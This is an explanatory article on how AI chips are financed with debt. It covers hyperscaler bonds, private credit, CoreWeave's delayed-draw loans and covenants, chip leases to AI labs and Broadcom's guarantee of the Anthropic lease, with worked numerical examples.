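# Debt financing of AI chips and the dispute over circular deals

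## What is being financed, by whom and on what scale?

Debt financing of AI chips is the use of borrowed money to buy the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. The lenders are banks, insurers and investment funds, which rely for repayment partly on the chips and partly on the contracts of the companies that will use them. The borrower is often a company that exists only to own the equipment and owe the debt. Since 2023, computing has grown from a minor user of corporate credit into one of the largest.

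Some companies that sell chips and computing power also invest in their customers or guarantee their customers' debts. Critics call these arrangements circular deals because the seller also finances the buyer, and argue that the deals make demand look stronger than it is.

### One chip, from maker to user

Chipmakers sell AI chips to cloud companies, which install them in data centres and rent out their computing power. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller ones that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are called neoclouds. The heaviest users of the rented chips are AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that develop large AI models. The labs sell access to their models to businesses and the public.

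Money moves in the opposite direction, and much more slowly. In an invented example with round figures, a neocloud pays a chipmaker $50,000 at about the time of delivery for one chip and its share of the surrounding server and cabling. An AI lab has agreed to rent the chip around the clock for four years at $2.50 an hour. The neocloud therefore receives $21,900 a year, in monthly instalments, and keeps $16,900 after paying for electricity, space and staff. It recovers its outlay in about three years. The lab collects perhaps $20 a month from a subscriber who can cancel next month. If subscriptions do not cover the rent, the lab makes up the difference with investors' money.

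Somebody has to finance the chip during those three years. The neocloud's owners can put in equity, which is their own money and entitles them to whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Or a lender can provide debt, which gives it a fixed claim to interest and repayment but no share in the profits. Suppose the owners put up $10,000 and the neocloud borrows $40,000 over four years at 10 percent. Loan payments then take about $12,600 a year, which leaves the owners about $4,300 a year, plus an old chip at the end. If the rent falls by a quarter, the neocloud has only $11,400 a year after running costs and cannot pay its lender in full.

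The cost of capital is the average return that lenders and owners together require. If the owners in the example want 20 percent on their fifth of the money and the lender wants 10 percent on the rest, the cost of capital is 12 percent. Replacing equity with cheaper debt lowers it, as long as the lender does not raise its rate. That rate is usually a reference rate, such as SOFR, the US overnight rate, plus a spread. With SOFR at 4 percent, a loan at 10 percent has a spread of six percentage points.

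A lender will accept a smaller spread if it has collateral, in this case the chip, which it may seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. If the neocloud defaults with $30,000 still outstanding and the chip sells for $18,000, the lender loses $12,000. The debt's credit rating also affects who can buy it, because many insurers and pension funds require investment-grade debt, which a rating agency has rated Baa3 or BBB- or better.

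Private credit means loans that investment funds and insurers make directly and that do not trade on public markets. For example, a fund might lend a neocloud $170 million on terms the two negotiate and keep the loan until it is repaid. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company set up to own particular assets and owe the debt that paid for them. A neocloud might set one up to buy 10,000 chips, sign the AI lab's rental contract and borrow against both. If the SPV fails, its lenders can claim the chips and the contract, but they cannot claim the neocloud's other assets unless the neocloud guaranteed the debt.

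### Why the borrowing grew

Until recently, the largest buyers of AI chips hardly needed to borrow to pay for them. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, covers five of these buyers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They had long carried less debt than other American firms and paid for most of their investment out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in from customers after running costs. Then their capital expenditure, the spending on long-lived things such as buildings and servers, rose steeply, both in dollars and as a share of revenue. By January 2026, their free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, had fallen below their capital expenditure.

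A company can invest more than its free cash flow without borrowing, because free cash flow is what remains after investment. If it brings in $100 and invests $55, its free cash flow is $45, but it has paid for the whole investment from its own cash. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore based their argument for a shift to debt mainly on where spending was heading. A month earlier, analysts at Bank of America had taken a similar view of the companies' current finances. Fortune (2025) reported that they expected the same five companies to have operating cash flow of $577 billion in 2025, up from $378 billion in 2023, and thought the companies could still pay for their near-term plans in cash. The analysts believed the companies were selling bonds for flexibility and a better cost of capital.

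The research group Epoch AI calculated from company filings that the five companies' infrastructure spending was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At those rates, the ratio of spending to cash flow rises about 38 percent a year, so a company that spends half its cash flow on infrastructure today would spend all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined spending would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

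Later evidence fits that path fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the BIS put the five companies' AI-related spending for 2025 and 2026 at more than $1 trillion, which was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow and forcing some of them to borrow. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, judged in November that strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' need to issue debt until this year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis covered ten large technology companies up to early 2026 and found that AI investment nearly matched operating cash flow among those building data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

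The St. Louis economists also found that chipmakers, unlike their customers, were paying for their expansion with internal funds. Nvidia has sold bonds as well, but chipmakers generally have spare cash while their customers are running short. This gives a chipmaker an obvious reason to consider lending some of its cash to a customer or investing it in one.

Aldasoro and colleagues gave several reasons why AI companies borrow instead of issuing new shares: their share prices are volatile, the periods in which they can sell stock on good terms are short, and new shares dilute the holdings of existing owners. Debt also lets a company spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which it earns rent. Companies tend to use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last, a sequence economists call the pecking order. There are exceptions, such as Alphabet, which recently raised $85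 billion in equity. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) explains that a rise in bond yields barely affected the hyperscalers while they could rely on their own cash, but may now reduce how much they invest. AI companies without much cash flow, including most neoclouds and labs, never had that protection and turned to outside funding earlier.

### Bonds, buildings and chips

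Press reports tend to add up everything that anyone borrows for AI. The total mixes three kinds of debt with quite different risks.

The hyperscalers' corporate bonds are the simplest form of this debt. Bondholders have a claim on the whole company, so an Alphabet bondholder can expect to be paid from search advertising revenue even if every AI chip Alphabet owns becomes worthless. The hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most with maturities of over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

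A data-centre loan pays for land, a building, power and cooling, and the lender relies on a tenant's long lease. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). The BIS describes a common structure in which investors supply the SPV's equity and the SPV borrows the rest through private placements, selling debt to a few chosen institutions. A hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a commitment to buy capacity. The hyperscaler's payments service the debt, most of which stays off its balance sheet. Because the hyperscaler has an investment-grade rating and may add a guarantee, some of this debt has investment-grade features even though the SPV is new and owns little besides one project. The BIS calls the practice "shadow borrowing".

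A chip loan pays for processors and the equipment around them. The lender relies on a rental contract with an AI lab or another customer and on the resale value of the hardware. The hardware ages quickly, and the lender wants to be repaid within a few years. Strictly defined, debt financing of AI chips means these loans and the leases that serve the same purpose. Hyperscaler bonds and data-centre loans are also relevant because the same companies often back all of these debts and because the categories overlap, as when one SPV owns both a building and the chips inside it.

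Most of the money also goes on the chips. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that IT equipment accounts for three quarters of the spending on a new data centre and the physical structure for one quarter. This split weakens one of the more reassuring arguments about the boom. In a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum at Sintra, Slok (2026) observed that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply much of the money, and argued that an investor with a 20-year horizon is a better source of finance for a data centre with a 20-year life than a bank whose depositors can leave overnight. Slok works at Apollo, itself a large lender in this market, but the point about depositors is sound. However, it is the building that lasts 20 years. A patient lender is less help in financing the equipment, because that loan has to be repaid while the hardware still brings in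 revenue.

### How much debt there is

The best official totals come from the Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, the first to include a section on borrowing for data centres. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures. Issuance of debt tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Its share of investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026. The Fed put the public debt outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion. This total excludes more than $3 trillion in leases, guarantees and purchase commitments that seven large technology companies have taken on and do not report as debt.

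Technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the $680 billion in debt, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Fed's findings. So chip loans to neoclouds make up a smaller part. But the mix is changing and now includes private debt, structured credit (debt cut into slices of differing risk) and project finance as well as ordinary bonds.

Two weeks later, the Bank of England gave a much lower share. It expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two central banks' figures do not contradict each other, because the Bank of England's covers only hyperscalers, not chipmakers or data-centre operators, and is a share of a larger total. $305 billion at 8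 percent implies a market of about $3.8 trillion, while the Fed's figures imply one of at most $2.2 trillion.

Private credit makes the full amount uncertain, as the Fed acknowledged. Companies have to disclose bonds they sell to the public, but a fund that lends to an SPV negotiates in private and keeps the loan on its own books, so outsiders learn of it from a press release, a commercial database or not at all. Aldasoro and colleagues used one such database to estimate that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier, and that the amount could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. None of these totals isolates loans against chips, so adding the $200 billion to the Fed's $1.1 trillion would not give the amount of chip debt. The $200 billion covers loans to any company the database classifies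 under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, including software businesses that may own no chips, and only 46 percent of the loans have collateral of any kind.

The estimate is more useful as evidence about loan pricing. Private credit funds charged AI-related companies an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for companies in other sectors. Lenders were therefore treating AI companies as about as risky as other borrowers, while the stock market valued them as exceptional. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows. This does not strictly follow, because a company can have an average risk of default and a small chance of enormous profit, which its lenders would not share. It also remains unclear whether the loans are sound, which depends on whether the chips'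 renters keep paying for the full term of the debt and how much the chips would sell for if they don't.

In the example of the $50,000 chip, the lender relied on an AI lab's promise to pay $2.50 an hour for four years as evidence of demand for computing. Suppose the chipmaker had bought shares in the lab a month before the lab signed. Some of the rent that services the loan might then be the chipmaker's own money coming back to it, and the contract would be weaker evidence of demand than the lender supposed.

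## How does a loan secured on AI chips work?

Much of the lending against AI chips is private, but CoreWeave, one of the largest borrowers, went public in March 2025 and has to file its important loan agreements with the US securities regulator. Many of its loans are delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which the borrower takes in instalments, up to a fixed maximum, as equipment arrives. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion facility from May 2026, covers nearly every step of such a loan, though the company blacked out its customers' names and some of the conditions.

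### From the customer's contract to the last repayment

The neocloud needs a customer before it seeks a loan. CoreWeave usually signs a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Such contracts accounted for 96 percent of CoreWeave's revenue when it was preparing to go public, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a history of these loans written for investors. Take-or-pay protects the lender if the customer leaves the chips idle, but not if CoreWeave fails to provide working chips, because a serious breach can give the customer the right to cancel.

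CoreWeave then puts the contract into an SPV. The SPV for DDTL 5.0 took over one customer contract from CoreWeave and signed a second one itself. Because the SPV borrows the money, owns the servers and collects the rent, CoreWeave's other creditors should not be able to seize the servers if CoreWeave goes bankrupt. But the SPV depends on CoreWeave for management services, so a bankruptcy could interrupt the computing, and with it the rent, even if the SPV kept the chips.

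The SPV can request an instalment of the loan once it has ordered servers. It gives the lenders' agent five business days' notice and supplies the purchase orders and a calculation of the contracted rent from those servers, so each instalment is tied to specific machines and the income from them. CoreWeave and its lenders defined the funding amount as 71.42 percent of the cost of buying and installing the equipment, plus the fees for arranging the loan. That is about $5 of debt for every $2 from elsewhere. CoreWeave can also buy servers first and later sell them to the SPV at their depreciated cost, if they have been in use for six months or less.

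The agreement sets conditions on delivery. The SPV must own the servers (or, under some tax arrangements, hold a first claim on them), and they must be at or near the data centre. Because chips earn no rent without electricity, the halls that will house them must have power, and the site must have contracts for enough electricity to last the whole customer contract. Insurance must also be in place. The SPV had until 30 September 2026 to draw the money, and paid a fee of 0.5 percent a year on the undrawn amount.

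When the servers are running, the customer's rent goes into an account that belongs to the SPV but over which the lenders have what lawyers call springing control. The SPV uses the account normally until a trigger, usually a default, allows the lenders' agent to take it over. Even before that, the SPV has to spend the money in a fixed order, known as a waterfall:

1. running costs due within 60 days, such as data-centre rent and electricity;
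2. the fees of agents and lawyers;
3. interest on the loan;
4. scheduled repayments of principal, the sum originally borrowed;
5. a reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's principal;
6. if a serious breach has given either side the right to end a customer contract, a locked account;
7. CoreWeave's management fees and any other expenses;
8. CoreWeave itself, as the owner.

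Running costs are paid before interest because an unpaid power company could cut off the electricity, and the chips would then stop earning the rent that the lenders rely on. CoreWeave is paid last, and can take money out only if the SPV is not in default, has made every payment due and has filled the reserve.

After the drawing period ends, the SPV must repay a set percentage of the loan each month and any remaining balance on 15 November 2031. CoreWeave did not publish the percentages. If a customer breaks its contract and pays damages, the SPV must use the damages to repay debt early. The SPV can also choose to repay early, but if it does so in the first three years, it must pay the lenders a premium for the interest they lose.

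### How much the lenders will lend

Two ratios largely determine the size of the loan. Loan-to-value is the debt divided by the value of the collateral. The debt service coverage ratio is the cash left after running costs, divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. At a coverage ratio of 1, the borrower has exactly enough cash to make its payments.

Suppose an SPV buys a $1 billion cluster, a large group of connected AI servers. It borrows $750 million at 9 percent and repays the principal in five equal yearly installments. The customer pays $350 million a year and running costs are $70 million, which leaves $280 million a year for the lenders and the owners.

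| Year | Debt at start ($m) | Interest ($m) | Principal ($m) | Debt service ($m) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 67.5 | 150 | 217.5 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 600 | 54.0 | 150 | 204.0 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 450 | 40.5 | 150 | 190.5 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 300 | 27.0 | 150 | 177.0 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 150 | 13.5 | 150 | 163.5 | 1.71 |

The owners put in the $250 million that the loan did not cover. If all goes well, they collect $447.5 million over five years and still have the chips. In the first year, which is the tightest, an 18 percent fall in rent would use up all the cash that would otherwise go to the owners.

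Banks look for coverage of at least 1.3, especially in the first few years, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis of loans for which Nvidia guarantees a minimum rent. The analysis found that this typically allows a loan of 70 to 80 percent of the equipment's value. CoreWeave's lenders asked for slightly more, requiring the DDTL 5.0 vehicle to maintain coverage of at least 1.35 from the end of the drawing period, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The invented cluster would fail that test in its first year. To pass, its owners would have to find a customer willing to pay $364 million a year or cut the loan to $715 million. The smaller loan would be 71.5 percent of the cluster's cost, almost the same proportion as CoreWeave's, although the similarity is partly a coincidence of the round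 figures.

The definition of coverage matters as much as the minimum. CoreWeave measures coverage over the previous three months and counts only cash received, not unpaid invoices. But debt service excludes any lump sum due on the loan's final day, so if that payment is large, coverage can look healthy until the month it is due.

Loan-to-value is a looser measure, because at the start "value" mostly means what the neocloud paid. Data Gravity searched the agreement for a later CoreWeave loan, DDTL 5.5, and found no mention of an appraisal, a residual value or a loan-to-value ratio. CoreWeave depreciates its servers evenly over six years. At that rate, the cluster in the example is worth $500 million after three years and secures $300 million of debt, so its loan-to-value has fallen from 75 to 60 percent. The improvement is real only if a buyer would pay $500 million for the servers.

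The owners don't always have to find the other $250 million themselves. CoreWeave's customers prepaid 15 to 25 percent of the contract value on signing, according to Data Gravity, which compares these payments to equity in CoreWeave's equipment. In the example, 15 percent of a five-year contract is $262.5 million, enough to cover the owners' entire share. But a prepayment is rent received early, so if the neocloud credits it evenly against later bills, the yearly rent falls to $297.5 million and first-year coverage falls to 1.05. That leaves the lender almost no margin of safety, so a careful lender would lend less.

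### When the money falls short

If the chips leave the factory late, the delay costs the SPV little under a delayed-draw loan, because it has not drawn the money and pays only the fee. At CoreWeave's rate, that would be about $1.9 million for six months on $750 million. A delay costs much more if it comes after the SPV has drawn the loan but before the customer starts paying, for example because the cooling doesn't work. If the cluster in the example starts three months late, it earns $210 million after running costs in its first year but owes $217.5 million, a shortfall of $7.5 million. With a six-month delay, the shortfall is $77.5 million. These figures assume that running costs also start late, but the shortfall would be larger if the landlord charged for the empty hall, as some may. Unlike the loan in the example, CoreWeave's requires no principal payments until the drawing period is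 over.

A customer that stops paying does more damage. If this happens at the start of the second year and the neocloud takes six months to find another customer at the same rent, the SPV collects $175 million that year. After running costs of $70 million, it has $105 million towards debt service of $204 million. A reserve on CoreWeave's terms would hold about $26 million, leaving a shortfall of $73 million. If the SPV cannot cover that, the lenders will turn to whoever guaranteed the loan.

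Lenders want to be able to act before the account is empty, so the loan includes covenants, which are promises that give them rights if the borrower breaks them. One covenant sets the minimum coverage ratio, and others restrict what the SPV can do with its money and assets, including how much more it can borrow. A borrower can break a covenant without missing a payment. At coverage of 1.2, for example, CoreWeave's lenders would be paid in full and on time but could still use those rights. CoreWeave can repair a coverage breach by putting its own cash into the SPV, which the calculation counts as operating income. This gives CoreWeave time to deal with a temporary problem, but it also means that a ratio of 1.35 may partly reflect CoreWeave's own cash rather than customer payments.

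If nobody repairs the breach, it can become an event of default. CoreWeave's summary of DDTL 5.0 also lists missed payments, bankruptcy, default on certain other debts and certain adverse events affecting the main contracts as events of default. After a default, the lenders can demand the whole loan at once, and overdue amounts carry an extra two percentage points of interest. The lenders have first claim on substantially everything the SPV owns, including its servers, bank accounts and customer contracts.

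The lenders also hold a pledge over all the shares in the SPV, which may be their most useful right. If they took the servers, they would have to find a new building, a power supply and a customer. Taking the shares would instead give them a company whose servers are already running and whose contracts may still be in force, though they would still need somebody to operate it. If the customer has gone bankrupt or cancelled, however, the contract is worth little and the lenders depend mainly on what the chips can earn elsewhere.

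The SPV's parent company can also guarantee the debt. CoreWeave guaranteed DDTL 5.0 in full. For DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, its guarantee covers only specified "bad acts", according to the loan filing reproduced by FinancialReports. Bad acts in such loans usually include fraud or misuse of the collateral. Without such an act, the DDTL 4.0 lenders would generally have no claim on CoreWeave's other assets, even if the customer failed to pay.

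The full guarantee is useful if one cluster opens late or one small customer fails, because CoreWeave can cover the gap with income from its other business. It would be worth much less if rents fell everywhere, because that other business relies on the same kind of customers and chips, and many of CoreWeave's lenders would need the company's support at the same time. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had debts of $25.15 billion and unrestricted cash of $2.24 billion, and it had lost $740 million in the quarter, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Many of its other chips already secure other loans, and those lenders would have first claim on them.

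### How CoreWeave's loans changed

CoreWeave, which began as a cryptocurrency miner, borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023 to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. The investment firm Upper90 had already lent against computer hardware, financing equipment for Crusoe, another neocloud, since 2019. According to Data Gravity, CoreWeave's deal was new because the company borrowed billions against AI chips and put the chips and the customer contracts into the same SPV. The lenders reportedly advanced about 70 cents for each dollar of equipment. They planned to recover their money from contracted rent before the chips became obsolete, with a sale of the used chips as a fallback. CoreWeave has kept the basic structure since then, but the lenders and the customers behind the loans have changed.

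| Date | Facility | Size | Led or arranged by | Customers behind the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | DDTL 1.0 | $2.3bn | Magnetar, Blackstone | Investment-grade customer |
| May 2024 | DDTL 2.0 | $7.5bn | Blackstone, Magnetar | Businesses and AI companies |
| July 2025 | DDTL 3.0 | $2.6bn | Morgan Stanley, MUFG | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | DDTL 4.0 | $8.5bn | MUFG, Morgan Stanley | Meta |
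| May 2026 | DDTL 5.0 | $3.1bn | Morgan Stanley, MUFG | Two customers below investment grade |
| August 2026 | DDTL 5.5 | $2.6bn | JPMorgan, MUFG | AI, financial and technology companies |

Private credit lenders led these loans before banks did. Blackstone and the hedge fund Magnetar also led the 2024 loan, joined by investors such as the Canadian pension manager CDPQ, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024). That loan was for equipment CoreWeave needed to fulfil contracts it had already signed. A year later, banks led the loan that CoreWeave raised to supply OpenAI.

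DDTL 4.0 was the first loan of this type to receive an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal. It received that rating mainly because the customer was Meta. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion supported the debt. The lenders' reliance on Meta, a much stronger company than CoreWeave, also helps explain why they could accept such a narrow guarantee from CoreWeave.

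CoreWeave then used the same structure for customers with weaker credit. For DDTL 5.0 it had to give a full guarantee, and the loan was rated below investment grade. CoreWeave described it as the first publicly syndicated loan of its kind, meaning the arranging banks offered pieces of it to a broad group of investors. The 2026 loans suggest that lenders will accept other protection in place of a strong customer, at a higher interest rate. This qualifies Nishball and colleagues' claim in July that lenders had almost no interest in anything except five-year contracts backed by a hyperscaler.

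### Debt that outlasts the contracts

Until August 2026, the customer contracts behind CoreWeave's DDTLs ran at least as long as the debt. The first exception was DDTL 5.5, which lasts about five years and is backed by contracts that average about three, according to CoreWeave (2026). When a contract ends, CoreWeave can renew it or rent the capacity to another customer, subject to conditions in the loan agreement. The customers reportedly include Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

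The billion-dollar cluster shows why a neocloud would want a loan that runs longer than its customer's contract. With a three-year contract and a three-year loan of $750 million, first-year debt service would be $317.5 million, more than the $280 million available. To keep coverage at 1.29, either the lender would have to cut the loan to about $514 million, leaving the owners to fund almost half the cost of the cluster, or the customer would have to pay 37 percent more rent. CoreWeave pointed out that shorter contracts often command higher prices, but it did not say how much higher. With a five-year loan, the neocloud can borrow the full $750 million against a three-year contract.

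The price is that the SPV still owes $300 million when the promise runs out. Debt service in the fourth year is $177 million and running costs are $70 million, so the SPV needs $247 million in rent to break even, or about 71 percent of what the first customer paid. What happens next depends on the new rent:

- If rent falls 20 percent, the SPV has $210 million for debt service. It can pay, but coverage is 1.19.
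- If rent falls 20 percent and the chips also stand idle for two months, it has about $163 million and cannot pay in full.
- If rent falls by half, it has $105 million and is $72 million short in year four and $58.5 million short in year five.

DDTL 5.5 has the same 1.35 coverage minimum as its predecessor, The Energy Mag reported. On those terms, the SPV in the example would need rent of $309 million in the fourth year, so the lenders could step in after a 12 percent fall from the old level, long before the 29 percent fall at which the money runs out. The covenant gives them an early warning and some bargaining power, but it does not oblige a new customer to pay the old rent. If rents have fallen across the market, seizing the cluster will not help the lenders much.

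A fall of 29 percent is plausible. Rental rates dropped from about $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026, according to Data Gravity. Those figures may exaggerate the danger, since an early price in a severe shortage is a poor guide to what customers on long contracts were paying. By July 2026 the market was tight again. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, and some of those asked for as much as the whole contract value in advance. A lender making a five-year loan that summer still had to guess what demand would be in 2029.

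CoreWeave presented the loan as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. This has some merit, since the lenders accepted a risk that earlier lenders had avoided. But they also obtained a full guarantee from CoreWeave and a higher interest rate than CoreWeave had first proposed. If the SPV repaid DDTL 5.5 in equal installments, roughly $1 billion of the $2.6 billion would remain when the average contract ended. To recover that remainder, the lenders are relying on customers who have not yet signed contracts and, if those customers do not appear, on CoreWeave.

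They will get some evidence before then, because CoreWeave's contracts from 2023 and 2024 begin to expire in 2027. The rents on renewal will show what customers pay for chips that are three or four years old. The lenders behind those early contracts have little at stake, because their loans were due to be repaid by the time the contracts ended. The rents matter more to the DDTL 5.5 lenders, who will already have lent the money by then.

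## How do funds buy chips and lease them to AI labs?

CoreWeave borrows money to buy chips, runs them itself and sells the computing. An AI lab can also rent the hardware directly from investors who have bought it. The lab still needs a building and electricity, but it doesn't have to come up with the purchase price, and the investors don't have to know how to run a data centre.

### From the investors' money to the lab's rent

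The investors set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which raises money and buys chips from the chipmaker. The SPV leases the chips to the lab for several years and uses the rent to pay its debts. In *AI chip financing*, an analysis of leases that Nvidia proposed in August 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects such SPVs to divide their debt into tranches, which are repaid in a set order. The SPV pays its senior lenders first, so they accept a lower interest rate. Junior lenders charge a higher rate because they take losses before senior lenders do. The owners' equity takes losses before either.

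Suppose an SPV buys $1 billion of chips and leases them to a lab for five years at $175 million a year. It raises $800 million from senior lenders at 6 percent, $100 million from junior lenders at 9 percent, and $100 million from its owners. Each year, about $154 million of the rent goes to the senior lenders as interest and principal, $9 million to the junior lenders as interest, and the remaining $12 million to the owners. When the lease ends, the SPV still owes $200 million to the senior lenders and $100 million to the junior lenders. It must sell or re-lease the five-year-old chips for $300 million to clear its debts, or for $400 million to also return the owners' original investment.

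If the SPV had charged enough rent to repay all the debt by the end of the lease, the rent would have been about $227 million a year. The lab pays $52 million a year less than that because someone else takes the risk that the old chips will be worth less than expected.

CoreWeave owns the special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) that borrow for it, so it keeps the chips after the loans are repaid and takes the loss if they are worth little by then. In a lease, the investors own the SPV and take the risk on the chips' later value, unless the lab or the chipmaker has promised to cover their losses.

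CoreWeave's customers pay for working computing power, whereas a company that leases equipment typically has to insure and maintain it, and keep paying even if it breaks down. If a lab leases chips on these terms, the lenders don't have to worry about a neocloud's competence. But they depend heavily on the lab, because the SPV may have no other tenant or business. If the lab goes bankrupt, the investors are left with chips in a building they don't own.

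Pinsent Masons advises companies considering a lease to check whether they can swap old chips for newer ones before the lease ends, and which side must comply with export controls while the SPV holds title. The firm also notes that leasing does not directly increase the number of new chips, because factories such as TSMC's limit supply however the customer pays. Leasing mostly changes which companies can afford to order chips.

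### What a residual value guarantee pays

In the example, the lenders are counting on $300 million from chips that will be five years old. A residual value guarantee moves part of that risk to a guarantor, which promises to make up the difference if the chips are worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends:

payment = max(0, guaranteed value − market value)

Suppose the chipmaker guarantees $200 million. The table shows what happens at the end of the lease, in millions of dollars.

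| Market value of the chips | Chipmaker pays | Senior lenders receive | Junior lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 250 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 120 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee equals the senior lenders' remaining claim, so they recover everything even if the chips are worthless. It does not cover the junior lenders, who lose money if the chips fetch less than $300 million. The chipmaker has in effect sold a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If the chipmaker estimates a 10 percent chance that the chips will be worthless, a 20 percent chance that they will fetch $120 million and a 70 percent chance that they will fetch $200 million or more, its expected cost is $36 million.

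A chipmaker is a natural guarantor because it knows more than a lender about its next products, and it can keep old chips useful by updating their software. It can also make old chips obsolete by releasing much better ones, and the guarantee makes it bear some of the resulting loss. But the chipmaker has to pay when used chips are cheap, which is likely to be when new ones are hard to sell.

A guarantee that applies only at the end of the lease does little to protect lenders if the lab stops paying earlier. Suppose the lab in the example defaults after two years, when the SPV owes its senior lenders $581 million, and the chips sell for $400 million. The senior lenders lose $181 million. The residual value guarantee pays nothing, because the chips are worth more than $200 million. If the chipmaker had guaranteed the rent instead, it would owe the remaining three payments, or $525 million.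 It could reduce its loss to $195 million by finding a new tenant at $110 million a year, and the lenders would lose nothing.

### The Anthropic leases

Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies and works with Google on its TPUs, guaranteed the rent in its first big lease deal. In June 2026, it announced a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone (Broadcom, 2026). The platform's first transaction was a $35 billion deal to supply Anthropic with computing capacity that uses more than one gigawatt of electricity. The chips are TPUs, which Broadcom calls XPUs, its name for custom AI processors.

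Apollo's lending business, Atlas SP Partners, formed the SPV, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. The chips were due to go into sites linked to Fluidstack, a neocloud, from mid-2026. Fluidstack can therefore house a very large cluster without buying its chips.

Quartz (2026) gives the terms of the debt, as Bloomberg reported them:

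| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

The tranches add up to $34.5 billion, so the announced figure is either rounded or includes some of the SPV's equity. The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year, a rough upper limit on the interest saved by Broadcom's backing of the A2 notes. The true saving is probably smaller, because the A2 notes also rank ahead of the B notes and would be safer even without Broadcom.

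Broadcom disclosed in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, that on 8 June it agreed to backstop a customer's lease obligations over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Broadcom did not name the customer, but the date, size and type of equipment all match the Anthropic deal. The Paypers describes a narrower promise to cover interest payments if Anthropic falls short, but the company's own filing is better evidence. Rent has to repay principal as well as interest, so a guarantee of the rent is worth much more to a lender than a guarantee of interest alone.

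Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. The maximum may be $29 billion, rather than the full $30 billion of notes it backs, because Anthropic will have paid some rent on the early racks before the last ones arrive. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold to reduce its loss. At the beginning of May, Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash, and its operations had brought in $18.8 billion over the previous six months. It could probably afford the whole $29 billion over several years, but not easily all at once.

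Investors other than Apollo and Blackstone took about half of the debt, according to Quartz. Banks also took part, and Morgan Stanley advised on the deal, according to Rallies' *Apollo and Blackstone Secure $35B Financing for Google’s AI Chip Leasing*. An adviser earns a fee and does not have to lend anything. The amount the banks lent does not appear to be public.

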